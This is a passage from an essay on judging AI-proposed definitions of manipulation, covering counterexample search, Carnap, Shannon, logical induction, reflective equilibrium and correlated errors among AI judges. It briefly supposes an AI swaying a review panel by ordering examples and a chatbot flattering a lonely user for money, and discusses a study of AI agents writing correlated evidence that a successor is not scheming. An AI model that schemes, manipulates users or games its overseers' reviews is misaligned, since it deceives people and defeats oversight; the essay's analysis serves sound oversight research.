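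The people also disagreed with one another. Each pair gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 across the ten pairs. Kappa between Opus and the majority verdict of the five people was 0.42. So there was some shared sense of what makes a good counterexample, but much less agreement than people reach when they count edges.

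The models seem to have run out of good objections before they ran out of faults. The falling rate of valid counterexamples could instead mean that the definitions improved and had fewer faults to find, but the accuracy scores stayed level. The models may also have made definitions worse by repairing faults that did not exist. Even at the start, the judge considered about half of the mixed group's counterexamples invalid, and each of these led to a repair.

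Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the game under the same conditions, so the experiment doesn't show that philosophers would have done better in 50 quick rounds. They point to the literature on causation, where human philosophers did improve their analyses, but the improvement took decades and has not ended in agreement. Newer models may also play better than Opus 4.5, which was Anthropic's most capable model when they ran the experiment.

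*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (October 2026) tested language models on randomly chosen mathematical conjectures. Many of the counterexamples they found were very simple, such as a network with a single point. The models often explained that their example refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and then suggested amendments that would exclude the example. Some of the mathematicians may have assumed that their conjecture did not cover such trivial cases. Like the hollow cube in Pi's account, these examples refute what someone wrote but perhaps not what they meant. A mathematician can usually say which cases they meant, but people may disagree about which cases a concept like manipulation is meant to cover.

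### What surviving a search shows

If people search for a counterexample to a definition and find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find one if the definition was wrong. Let p be that probability, and suppose for now that the searchers never reject a correct definition. Surviving the search is then like passing one of Pólya's tests, with a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − p). The last column shows how survival changes an initial 20% probability that the definition is right.

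| Chance of exposing a wrong definition | Likelihood ratio of survival | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 22% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 10 | 71% |
| 99% | 100 | 96% |

Long survival is therefore weak evidence for a definition or theorem if hardly anyone was searching for counterexamples. Bertrand Russell published the example of the stopped clock in 1948 to show that knowledge is more than true belief. The same example refutes the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but few philosophers noticed this until Gettier's paper appeared 15 years later. In the 1820s, August Crelle published a textbook with a proof of Euler's formula for all polyhedra, more than a decade after Lhuilier had published exceptions.

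Many weak attempts can together make a strong test if they are independent. If each has a 5% chance of exposing a wrong definition, 50 attempts have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But the searchers may all miss the same faults. If 30% of wrong definitions have only faults that none of them would notice, p cannot exceed 70%, and the ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, however long they search. The person who started at 20% could then reach at most about 45%.

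A definition's survival is also weaker evidence that it is correct when searchers accept bad counterexamples. If they reject 90% of wrong definitions but also half of the correct ones, a correct definition is 5 times as likely to survive as a wrong one (0.5 / 0.1), instead of the 10 times it would be if they rejected no correct ones. If someone repairs a definition to handle a particular counterexample, its success on that example is no evidence that it is right.

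### Repairing the definition of manipulation

Suppose the AI adds to its definition that making someone feel bad until they comply is also manipulation. This covers sulking, but it also covers a doctor whose honest warning frightens a patient into giving up smoking, so the AI excludes bad feelings that are a reasonable response to the facts. A critic then describes a chatbot that flatters a lonely user so that he keeps paying. The user believes nothing false and feels wonderful, so the definition does not count this as manipulation, and the AI adds another clause. The definition gets longer with each repair, and people could disagree about what "reasonable" means as much as they disagree about manipulation.

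The company could refuse to count sulking as manipulation, but its users would not know it had done so. The company would do better to promise users only that its systems will not influence them by planting false beliefs. This is less than it wanted to promise, but users can understand it.

The AI could also do what Lakatos's teacher did and find the step in its proof that fails when someone sulks. If the proof represents people only by their beliefs, the theorem leaves out every influence that works through mood, including guilt and flattery, and critics know where to look for more counterexamples. Finding that step is more useful than adding a clause about sulking. But the company can't replace the old concept with one that suits the proof, as mathematicians can, because its users will understand "manipulate" in the ordinary sense.

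A language model could propose thousands of cases and discard the clearly bad ones, since Opus was fairly reliable at discarding such cases. People should judge the rest, because the raters rejected about half of the cases Opus accepted. The company should also set aside some cases before the AI begins its repairs and keep them secret. If the repaired definition handles the published cases well and the secret ones badly, the AI has been fitting it to the published cases.

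To estimate p, the company could ask philosophers to write definitions with deliberate faults and see how many the searchers expose. It should avoid concepts that philosophers have discussed at length. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may do well on lying, consent and knowledge because their training data include so much about them. If the searchers exposed 80% of the planted faults, a correct definition would be five times as likely to survive the search as a faulty one, and survival would raise a 20% chance that the AI's definition is right to 56%. That figure would probably be too high, because planted faults are ones that somebody has already thought of.

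## Accepting a definition because it is useful or fits considered judgments

A counterexample refutes a definition only if the definition is meant to match the concept people already have, and scientists sometimes want a different concept. People once counted whales as fish, but zoologists found it more useful to group cold-blooded animals that have backbones and gills. Although that definition leaves out whales, nobody now thinks they refute it.

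One reason to accept a definition that nobody can prove right is that it is useful. Another is that it fits the judgments people still hold after careful reflection.

### Carnap's four criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that we should first use examples to make clear which use of the old concept we have in mind. Alfred Tarski, for instance, defined "true" as it applies to sentences, not as in "true friend". Carnap then proposed four criteria for the new concept:

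- Similarity: it serves the purposes we had in mind, even if it does not apply to exactly the same things.
- Exactness: the rules for using it are clear, ideally because it belongs to a precise theory.
- Fruitfulness: it helps us to state general laws or prove theorems.
- Simplicity: it is no more complicated than the other criteria require.

These criteria are matters of degree, and they can conflict. The zoologists gave up some similarity for fruitfulness, because knowing that an animal is a fish in their sense tells us more about it. Exactness can also get in the way of fruitfulness. Carnap thought that some psychological concepts might have no adequate numerical version, in which case researchers would do better to look for useful comparisons or categories. He gave simplicity the least weight and used it mainly to choose between concepts that did equally well otherwise.

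The AI's original definition of manipulation, which requires a false belief, is exact and simple, and the AI has proved a theorem with it. But it matches the ordinary concept poorly because it leaves out sulking. Each clause added to improve the match makes the definition less simple. Carnap gave no formula for weighing these criteria. He thought some replacements for a concept suit a given purpose better than others, but that none is the single correct one.

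Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept does not solve a philosophical problem but only changes the subject. Carnap answered that many of these problems exist only because ordinary language is imprecise. His own work on evidence is a good example. Two assumptions about evidence look harmless:

1. Evidence confirms any theory that implies it.
2. If evidence confirms a theory, it also confirms whatever follows from the theory.

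Suppose we see a white swan. The claim "this swan is white and the moon is made of cheese" implies what we saw, so by the first assumption our observation confirms the claim. The claim also implies that the moon is made of cheese, so by the second assumption seeing a white swan confirms that too. The same argument shows that any observation confirms any claim.

Carnap showed that "confirms" has two meanings. Evidence can raise a claim's probability, or it can make that probability pass some threshold. The panel's approval raised the sceptic's probability for the AI's definition from 20% to 43%, so it confirmed the definition in the first sense, but not in the second if the threshold is 50%. The first assumption is true only if "confirms" means raising probability, and the second only if it means passing a threshold, so the absurd conclusion no longer follows.

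Carnap's reply works here because people had been using the ordinary word for two different ideas. The reply is weaker when people care about the ordinary concept itself, as the company's users do with manipulation.

### Shannon's entropy

In 1948 Claude Shannon, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, needed a measure of how much information a source of messages produces. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon 1948), he treats this as the question of how uncertain we are about what the source will produce next. He asks for a quantity H that meets three conditions:

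1. Small changes in the probabilities make only small changes in H.
2. If all the outcomes are equally likely, H is larger when there are more of them.
3. If we split a choice into stages, H is the sum of the uncertainties of the stages, each weighted by how often we reach it.

Only one formula meets all three, apart from the choice of unit. Suppose a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. We can find H for this source in the following way:

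1. We take the uncertainty of one fair coin toss as the unit and call it a bit. Choosing among eight equally likely outcomes is the same as tossing a coin three times, so by the third condition it has an uncertainty of 3 bits. In general, n equally likely outcomes have an uncertainty of log₂ n bits.
2. We imagine eight equally likely tickets, four marked A, two marked B, one marked C and one marked D. Drawing a ticket gives each letter the right probability.
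3. We can split the draw into choosing a letter and then choosing one of the tickets with that letter. The second stage has an uncertainty of 2 bits for A, 1 bit for B, and none for C or D. The average is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.25 bits.
4. The two stages together must come to 3 bits, so the choice of letter accounts for 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 bits.

The same reasoning works for any probabilities that are fractions, and the first condition extends it to the rest. The result is

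H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ),

which Shannon called entropy, after a similar formula in physics.

This argument resembles Turing's and Kreisel's because it derives a definition from conditions on an informal notion. But Shannon wrote that the theorem was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and that he gave it chiefly to make his definitions plausible. He thought the definitions were really justified by their implications.

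The most important of these concerns codes. If we write messages in 0s and 1s, no code that lets us recover every message can use fewer than H digits per letter on average. We can also get as close to H as we like by encoding long blocks of letters together. For the four letters above, we can reach H exactly:

| Letter | Probability | Code | Digits × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
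| B | 1/4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 0.375 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 0.375 |

The code averages 1.75 digits per letter, equal to the entropy. No code in the table is the beginning of another, so we can read 0110100 only as ACBA. A typical message of 8,000 letters needs about 14,000 digits in this code and would need 16,000 in a code that used two digits for every letter.

Entropy also lets us measure how much information gets through a noisy line. Suppose we send 1,000 random binary digits a second and the line changes one in a hundred. We subtract our remaining uncertainty about what was sent, which is about 81 bits a second because we don't know which digits are wrong, so about 919 bits a second get through. Counting the 990 correct digits instead is a natural mistake. Shannon points out that if the line were so bad that every received digit was no better than a coin toss, half would still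 be correct, and we would count 500 bits a second as getting through when none do. He proved that someone who could see both ends of the original line would need to send about 81 bits a second of corrections to remove nearly all the errors.

Entropy is quite different from the ordinary idea of information. Warren Weaver, in his introduction to the theory, warned that a message full of meaning and a nonsense message can contain exactly the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. That did not matter to engineers, who have to transmit both. Someone can deny that entropy measures information and still need it to work out how many digits to send.

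### Probability without an agreed meaning

Mathematicians accept the standard axioms of probability even though people disagree about what a probability is. Andrei Kolmogorov published the axioms in 1933:

1. The probability of an event is never less than 0.
2. The probability that one of the possible outcomes happens is 1.
3. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

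The axioms of probability imply that if the probability of rain tomorrow is 30%, the probability of no rain is 70%, but they do not settle what the 30% refers to. John Venn explained probabilities as frequencies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*. On this view, the 30% means that about 30 of every 100 days like today are followed by a day with rain. Many philosophers of science now treat probability as a rational person's degree of belief. Carnap thought there were two concepts of probability, one for frequencies and one for how strongly evidence supports a claim, and that both obeyed the axioms.

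The disagreement has practical consequences. A statistician who accepts only frequencies can say how often a test would mislead us about useless drugs, but would also have to accept degrees of belief to say that a particular drug has a 90% chance of working.

Both sides also have reasons to question Kolmogorov's extension of the third axiom to infinitely many events. Frequencies can violate the extended version. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, every number appears once, so each has a long-run frequency of 0, but the frequency of getting some number is 1. Bruno de Finetti, who thought of probabilities as degrees of belief, rejected the extension. Kolmogorov admitted that it was hard to say what it meant in practice, and adopted it because it had proved expedient. Most mathematicians have since adopted it too.

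Researchers could adopt the AI's definition of manipulation in this way, proving hundreds of theorems with it and teaching it to students while still disagreeing about whether it describes manipulation. Their acceptance would show that the formal theory was worth having, but the company's promise depends on the definition accurately describing manipulation.

### Logical induction

In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, defended a definition by showing how much followed from it. They were studying reasoning under uncertainty about mathematical facts, which Carlsmith lists as conceptual alignment research.

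Ordinary probability theory cannot describe uncertainty about logical facts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, or from anything else. The laws of probability require us to be at least as sure of a consequence as of what implies it, so we would have to be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as we are that 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit should give this a probability of about 10%.

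Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who gives it a probability of 40% will buy or sell shares at 40 cents. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader who uses a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

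Many kinds of bad reasoning violate this single criterion:

- Suppose the price of a statement keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader can buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high price and repeat, gaining at least 20 cents each time. A logical inductor's probabilities must therefore settle down.
- Suppose the reasoner keeps giving a probability of 80% to each of two statements that cannot both be true. A trader who sells one share in each collects $1.60 and has to pay out at most $1.
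- Suppose the reasoner always gives a probability of 30% to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7. If only about a tenth of these claims turn out to be true, a trader can make money by betting against them.

The paper gives an algorithm that satisfies the criterion, though it is not obvious that any reasoner could. For any trading strategy, one can find prices at which it gains almost nothing. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing number of strategies into one large trader and sets prices at which that trader gains almost nothing.

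Garrabrant and colleagues also collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner, some from 1950 or earlier. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow. These include making well-calibrated predictions and trusting its future beliefs more than its present ones. The algorithm lacks three of the properties. It is too slow to use, it cannot select which questions deserve attention, and its confidence in a general claim need not approach certainty as it sees more and more instances of the claim. No algorithm that is computable and consistent in the limit can avoid this last failure. The paper leaves open whether the algorithm has the other two properties.

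Several of the ten properties are ways of not losing bets, so the ten successes are not ten separate pieces of evidence. But the history of the work makes them more impressive. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction* (Garrabrant 2018), the paper's lead author describes nearly three years of proposals that failed or seemed ugly. He wanted both sensible probabilities for unpredictable statements and beliefs that become consistent in the limit. In February 2016, he noticed that both were special cases of being impossible for a gambler to exploit. The first algorithm based on this idea already had nearly all the properties in the final paper, so he could not have chosen the criterion to produce them.

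The criterion also has some odd consequences. For example, the final probabilities that a logical inductor approaches do not satisfy the criterion. Some researchers find this troubling and others only puzzling, and they cannot settle the disagreement by calculation.

Ten years later, most of what people have built on logical induction is more theory. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, calls it an early attempt, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests improving the model to make progress on reasoning with limited resources. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, developed a related account of decision-making, in which an agent keeps testing hypotheses that predict high rewards and follows those whose predictions hold up. Posts on LessWrong's *logical induction* page include a result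 that logical inductors do not form a convex set, so a mixture of two logical inductors need not be one. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, still presents the theory to mathematicians as one way for a program to estimate what another program will do before it can prove anything about it.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) comes closer to a practical application. If a language model gives a claim a probability of 70% and its negation 50%, a bettor can sell it both bets for $1.20 and pay out only $1. Dragonevskiy trained small models against such bettors and reduced the profit available from bets on a claim and its negation about a hundredfold. Half of the first runs ended with the models giving uninformative answers, but an extra term in the training objective prevented this. In the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the remaining consistency came with near-total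 confidence on most questions, and the method does not correct false beliefs about facts. The experiments borrow the idea of a limited trader but do not use a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues called their own algorithm "ultimately impractical". The theory has many elegant consequences, but it has not yet given engineers something they need to know for their work, as Shannon's result about codes did. The properties that follow from the criterion are mainly evidence that it fits what people already thought about good reasoning.

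### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers often defend principles by arguing that they fit people's judgments. According to the encyclopedia article *Reflective Equilibrium*, Nelson Goodman described this method in 1955. He argued that the rules of logic are justified by their agreement with the particular inferences we accept. We reject the rule "if A implies B, and B is true, then A is true" because it would let us conclude that every animal is a dog. We also reject particular inferences when they break a rule we are unwilling to give up.

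In reflective equilibrium, we start with considered judgments, which are those we make when we are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain, and then adjust principles and judgments until they agree. John Rawls named the method and applied it to justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

Suppose Anna promised her dying aunt to look after the aunt's garden. After the funeral she thinks it would be fine to sell it, because her aunt will never know. She adopts the principle that breaking a promise is wrong only if it upsets someone. Then she imagines promising a friend not to read his diary and reading it while he is away. She is sure this would be wrong even if he never found out, so she gives up the principle. She now thinks a promise gives the other person a claim on her that only a serious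 need can override. This implies she should keep the garden. She was never very sure that selling it would be fine, and she notices that she stood to gain from the sale, so she changes her mind about that too.

If Anna stopped there, she would have what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide one, she would also have to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories, such as those about whether we can harm the dead. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this task.

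The most serious objection is that the result can be consistent and wrong. Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think our initial judgments are credible. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give the extreme case of someone who starts out confident that we ought to kill people at random. He could also reach an equilibrium, with principles that support that judgment.

Defenders reply that the killer would have to test his view against every relevant argument. They add that science has the same problem, since a committed creationist can follow scientific procedures and still reach unreasonable conclusions. But the creationist has to keep explaining away fossils that everyone can examine, while only the killer's own other judgments can count against his view. If people with bad starting judgments reach an equilibrium as often as people with good ones, reaching one is no evidence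 of being right.

Different people may also reach different equilibria. One member of the company's panel might decide that manipulation always involves a trick, and that nagging is only pressure. Another might decide that manipulation is any way of bypassing a person's judgment, and that nagging does this by wearing people down. Both views could survive long reflection. T. M. Scanlon suggests that two such people should trace where they diverged and ask whether either would now decide differently. If neither would, he accepts that both views may be equally justified. A philosopher can leave the disagreement there, but the company has to choose one view or promise to avoid whatever either panelist counts as manipulation.

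Even one person may reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they consider cases. In a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, the order and wording of moral examples affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. An AI that presented examples with its definition of manipulation could therefore influence the panel's verdict by choosing their order. The company could show each panelist the examples in a different random order, and treat the panel's approval as weak evidence if the verdict changed with the order.

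The company could also ask its users. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit did something similar when they revised their theory of social disadvantage after interviewing disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them. Users' judgments about particular cases may be especially valuable because most users, unlike philosophers, have no theory of manipulation to defend.

Philosophers have relied on reflective equilibrium for decades without agreeing on exactly what it requires. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) found almost no earlier attempts to state the method formally. The method's popularity mostly shows that philosophers find it hard to work without it.

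### Definitions that arrive faster than people can use them

Shannon published his definition and the theorems that justified it in the same paper, so mathematicians could check them straight away. Practical use took longer. David Huffman published a method for finding the best code of the kind in the table in 1952, and engineers first came close to the limit for noisy lines in 1993. By then statisticians had adopted related measures, helped by Solomon Kullback's 1959 book (as the article *Information Theory* recounts). Mathematicians had been calculating probabilities for centuries before Kolmogorov, so they could see at once that his axioms gave the results they relied on. People have now used the axioms for more than ninety years without settling what the probabilities mean.

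A company using AI may not have this much time. Suppose the AI proposes a hundred definitions of manipulation a week, and the company can try out one at a time with real users, for six months each. After a year, the company will have tried 2 of the 5,200 definitions proposed.

The company could reject many of the others by following Garrabrant's example. Before the AI starts, people with opposing theories would write down properties that any good definition should have. For example, dividing a manipulative message into two should not make it harmless, and a system should not avoid responsibility by getting a second system to do the manipulating. The AI would have to prove that its definition has these properties, and Lean could check thousands of such proofs. The AI should not write the list itself, because it could easily choose properties that its definition already has.

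This would remove bad definitions without identifying a good one. The definition based on false beliefs could have both properties and still leave out sulking. The AI could also prove thousands more theorems from a definition, but people have proved theorems about logical induction for ten years without learning whether the definition works in practice.

Carlsmith notes that people could let automated research continue while they evaluate it, and intervene only when they find a problem. That would suit a definition the company uses internally, for instance to compare training methods, because the company can withdraw the definition and repeat the comparison. It would need to record which later results depend on the definition, since the AI might use it within weeks to define consent, honesty and undue pressure. A promise to users is harder to withdraw, because some of them will already have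 relied on it.

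## When agreement is evidence: independence among people and among AI systems

A company that can't try out a hundred definitions a week could instead have expert judges, human or AI, vote on each one. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that a majority can be far more reliable than any of the people voting. His proof assumes that the voters make their mistakes independently, which is often false of people and even more often of AI systems.

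### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem applies under three conditions:

- The question has two possible answers, one of them correct.
- Every judge has the same chance of being right, and it is better than half.
- The judges are independent, so learning that one of them got a question wrong does not make it more likely that another did.

If so, a larger panel is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and its chance of doing so approaches 100% as it grows. (We use odd numbers of judges to avoid ties.)

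Suppose each judge is independently right 60% of the time. With three judges, all are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

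Unanimous approval is even stronger evidence. An approval from one of the 60% judges has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and we can multiply the ratios of independent judges. Ten approvals therefore have a combined ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. They would raise the sceptic's 20% confidence in the AI's definition of manipulation to about 94%.

Smith doubted that philosophers are right more often than not, but thought they were probably independent enough for the theorem to apply. They may be less independent than Smith thought.

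### What shared mistakes do to a vote

Suppose judges are still right 60% of the time on average, but some questions mislead most of them. Each judge is right 80% of the time on two thirds of the questions and 20% of the time on the other third.

| Number of judges | Majority right if mistakes are independent | Majority right if some questions mislead most judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
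| 11 | 75% | 66% |
| 101 | 98% | 67% |

Adding judges makes the panel almost certain to be right about the easy questions and wrong about the misleading ones. Ten unanimous approvals now have a likelihood ratio of only 2, because the ten judges are all wrong half as often as they are all right. Those approvals raise the sceptic's 20% to 33%, whereas a single approval would have raised it to 27%.

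Statisticians summarize the loss as an effective number of judges. Let r be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If n judges have errors with variance σ², the variance of their average error is (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The average error of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

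With a correlation of 0.3, 100 judges count as 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3, independent judges. However many judges we add, this number never exceeds 1/r, which is also about 3.3 here. In the example with misleading questions, the correlation is 1/3, so no panel could count as more than three independent judges.

The formula describes how much the average varies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) caution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right, and that three independent judges could not simply replace the larger panel.

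### How people come to make the same mistakes

Deference is the easiest kind of dependence to prevent. If six members of a ten-person panel vote with the chair out of respect, the panel has only four independent opinions. The company can prevent this by collecting written verdicts before the panelists speak to each other.

People who think for themselves may still have learned from the same teachers and books. If every textbook treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, ten readers can reach that view without consulting each other. The company could choose panelists who trained in different places, although philosophers everywhere read many of the same works.

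A shared starting assumption is harder to find, because nobody thinks to question it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light needed in order to travel. Physicists in many countries accepted it, and asking more of them would not have exposed the mistake. They gave it up because of Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity.

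Nobody can measure the correlation between philosophers' errors without knowing the right answers, but we can compare philosophers with other groups. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasts, cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Analytic philosophers probably have more in common than forecasters do, since they train in similar departments and cite the same papers. Even at 0.3, the 900 or so philosophers who answered the 2009 survey would count as about three independent judges. Agreement between philosophers from traditions that had hardly read each other would be stronger evidence, just as Turing's definition gained weight because he reached it without knowing about the work at Princeton.

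### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute think that dependence may be worse when AI systems do alignment research. They consider a plan in which AI agents study whether the next generation of agents is safe, and people combine the results into an overall estimate of the risk. The main risk they consider is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

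In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. If we treat the papers as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how agents behave without anyone noticing, and an error in that theory would undermine the evidence in all of them.

Suppose we start with a 50% chance that the successor is scheming, and each favourable paper halves the odds. Ten such papers reduce the odds to 1 to 1,024, or about 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, in which case they would be favourable whether or not the successor is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 17%, and a thousand more papers of the same kind would barely lower it.

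Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of such correlations:

- The agents share weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), training data and training methods.
- The human reviewers share biases.
- The research itself reuses assumptions and methods.

The agents' mistakes may also match the reviewers' blind spots, since training on human approval leaves in place the errors that people don't notice.

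Measuring the correlation between each pair of papers would not solve the problem, because a group can be dependent even when no pair is. For example, if you toss two fair coins and record whether each lands heads and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. The formula for the effective number of judges uses only pairwise correlations, so it would treat the three as fully independent.

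Bowkis and colleagues considered having an agent pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer correlations to work out, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice. Their argument does not show how strong the correlations are in practice. We need measurements for that, and so far most come from questions with known answers.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so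 did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so any two test-takers would agree more often than by chance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allows for this by estimating from the other models how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs from its 38 models still gave the same wrong answers more often than expected.

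*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) examines how correlated errors affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. Kohli counted as correct the majority label from a hundred people who had judged each pair. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

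Kohli estimates that ten people judging the same sentences would count as roughly four to six independent judges. The comparison slightly favors people, since people supplied the answers that define an error. But the models shared errors to a similar degree on a different task, choosing the better of two replies. Asking the models to reason step by step before judging sentences made their errors more alike.

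Hossain and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two replies 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports similar dependence among judges that check product labels for online shops. The table also includes the forecasting study, in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the answers to 568 questions.

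| Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: five small open-weight models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| 21 judge configurations checking product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 | *SynthAVE* |
| 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| 3 models forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |

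The forecasting result is probably the most relevant to conceptual questions, because forecasters also have to weigh arguments without being able to look up the answer.

These figures suggest that when a second AI system arrives on its own at the first one's definition of manipulation, its agreement adds roughly a quarter of the evidence that an independent team's would. At a correlation of 0.56, two systems count as about 1.3 independent judges.

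### When agreement between models works

Agreement is much better evidence in mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu 2026) had one model write twelve solutions to each of 30 competition problems. The model's most frequent answer was right 36.7% of the time. The answer that four models from different families most often reached independently was right 56.7% of the time, the best score possible when choosing among those solutions.

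The method works because there are many ways to get a mathematics problem wrong, so models that make different mistakes get different numbers, while those that avoid mistakes get the same one. The four models never all agreed on one wrong answer to these problems, but they did on 3% of a set of graduate-level science questions and on 14% of a broader set of multiple-choice questions.

When the company asks models to judge whether the AI's definition captures manipulation, all the models that are wrong give the same answer, because there is only one wrong answer. The company would learn more by having the models write their own definitions separately and comparing them, provided that wrong definitions differ from one another as wrong numerical answers do.

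There is reason to doubt that AI systems answer independently of one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time or a motto for a web page. They measured how similar the answers were with a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 10% and 20%.

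That comparison exaggerates the effect, because any two replies to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that replies with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still scored about 70%. They concluded that some convergence remains but is smaller than it first appeared. Nobody has a good human comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, they suspected that language models had written most of them.

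But even their more cautious analysis found a great deal of agreement about the idea itself. They asked 15 models to write 50 metaphors each for time, and 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river. No metaphor for time is the correct one, so correctness can't explain the models' agreement. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and it appeared many times in all the models' training data.

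### Trusting AI philosophers where they converge

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes using agreement between AI models to decide which of their philosophical conclusions to trust. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, regardless of their conclusions. The systems that did best would grade the next generation, and so on. If several lines of AI philosophers were developed this way, we could trust the conclusions they agreed on.

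As Bentham's Bulldog argues, systems that find the truth would probably converge, but the metaphors suggest that systems that don't find it would often converge too.

Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to pick up many human intuitions from their training data and counts this as an advantage, since a system without such intuitions might not see that pain is bad. But it also means that the systems start with many of the same intuitions. They are trained on the same philosophers, and *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic work, warns that training data can lead them to reproduce Western-centric canons. If all the models concluded that free will is compatible with determinism, they might only be repeating the most popular view among philosophers surveyed in 2009.

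Having human philosophers do the first round of grading would add to the problem. Graders are supposed to reward good reasoning rather than agreement, but it's hard to give high marks to an argument for a conclusion one finds absurd. If graders mark such arguments down, each generation would inherit some of the first graders' tastes, and several lines could converge on them.

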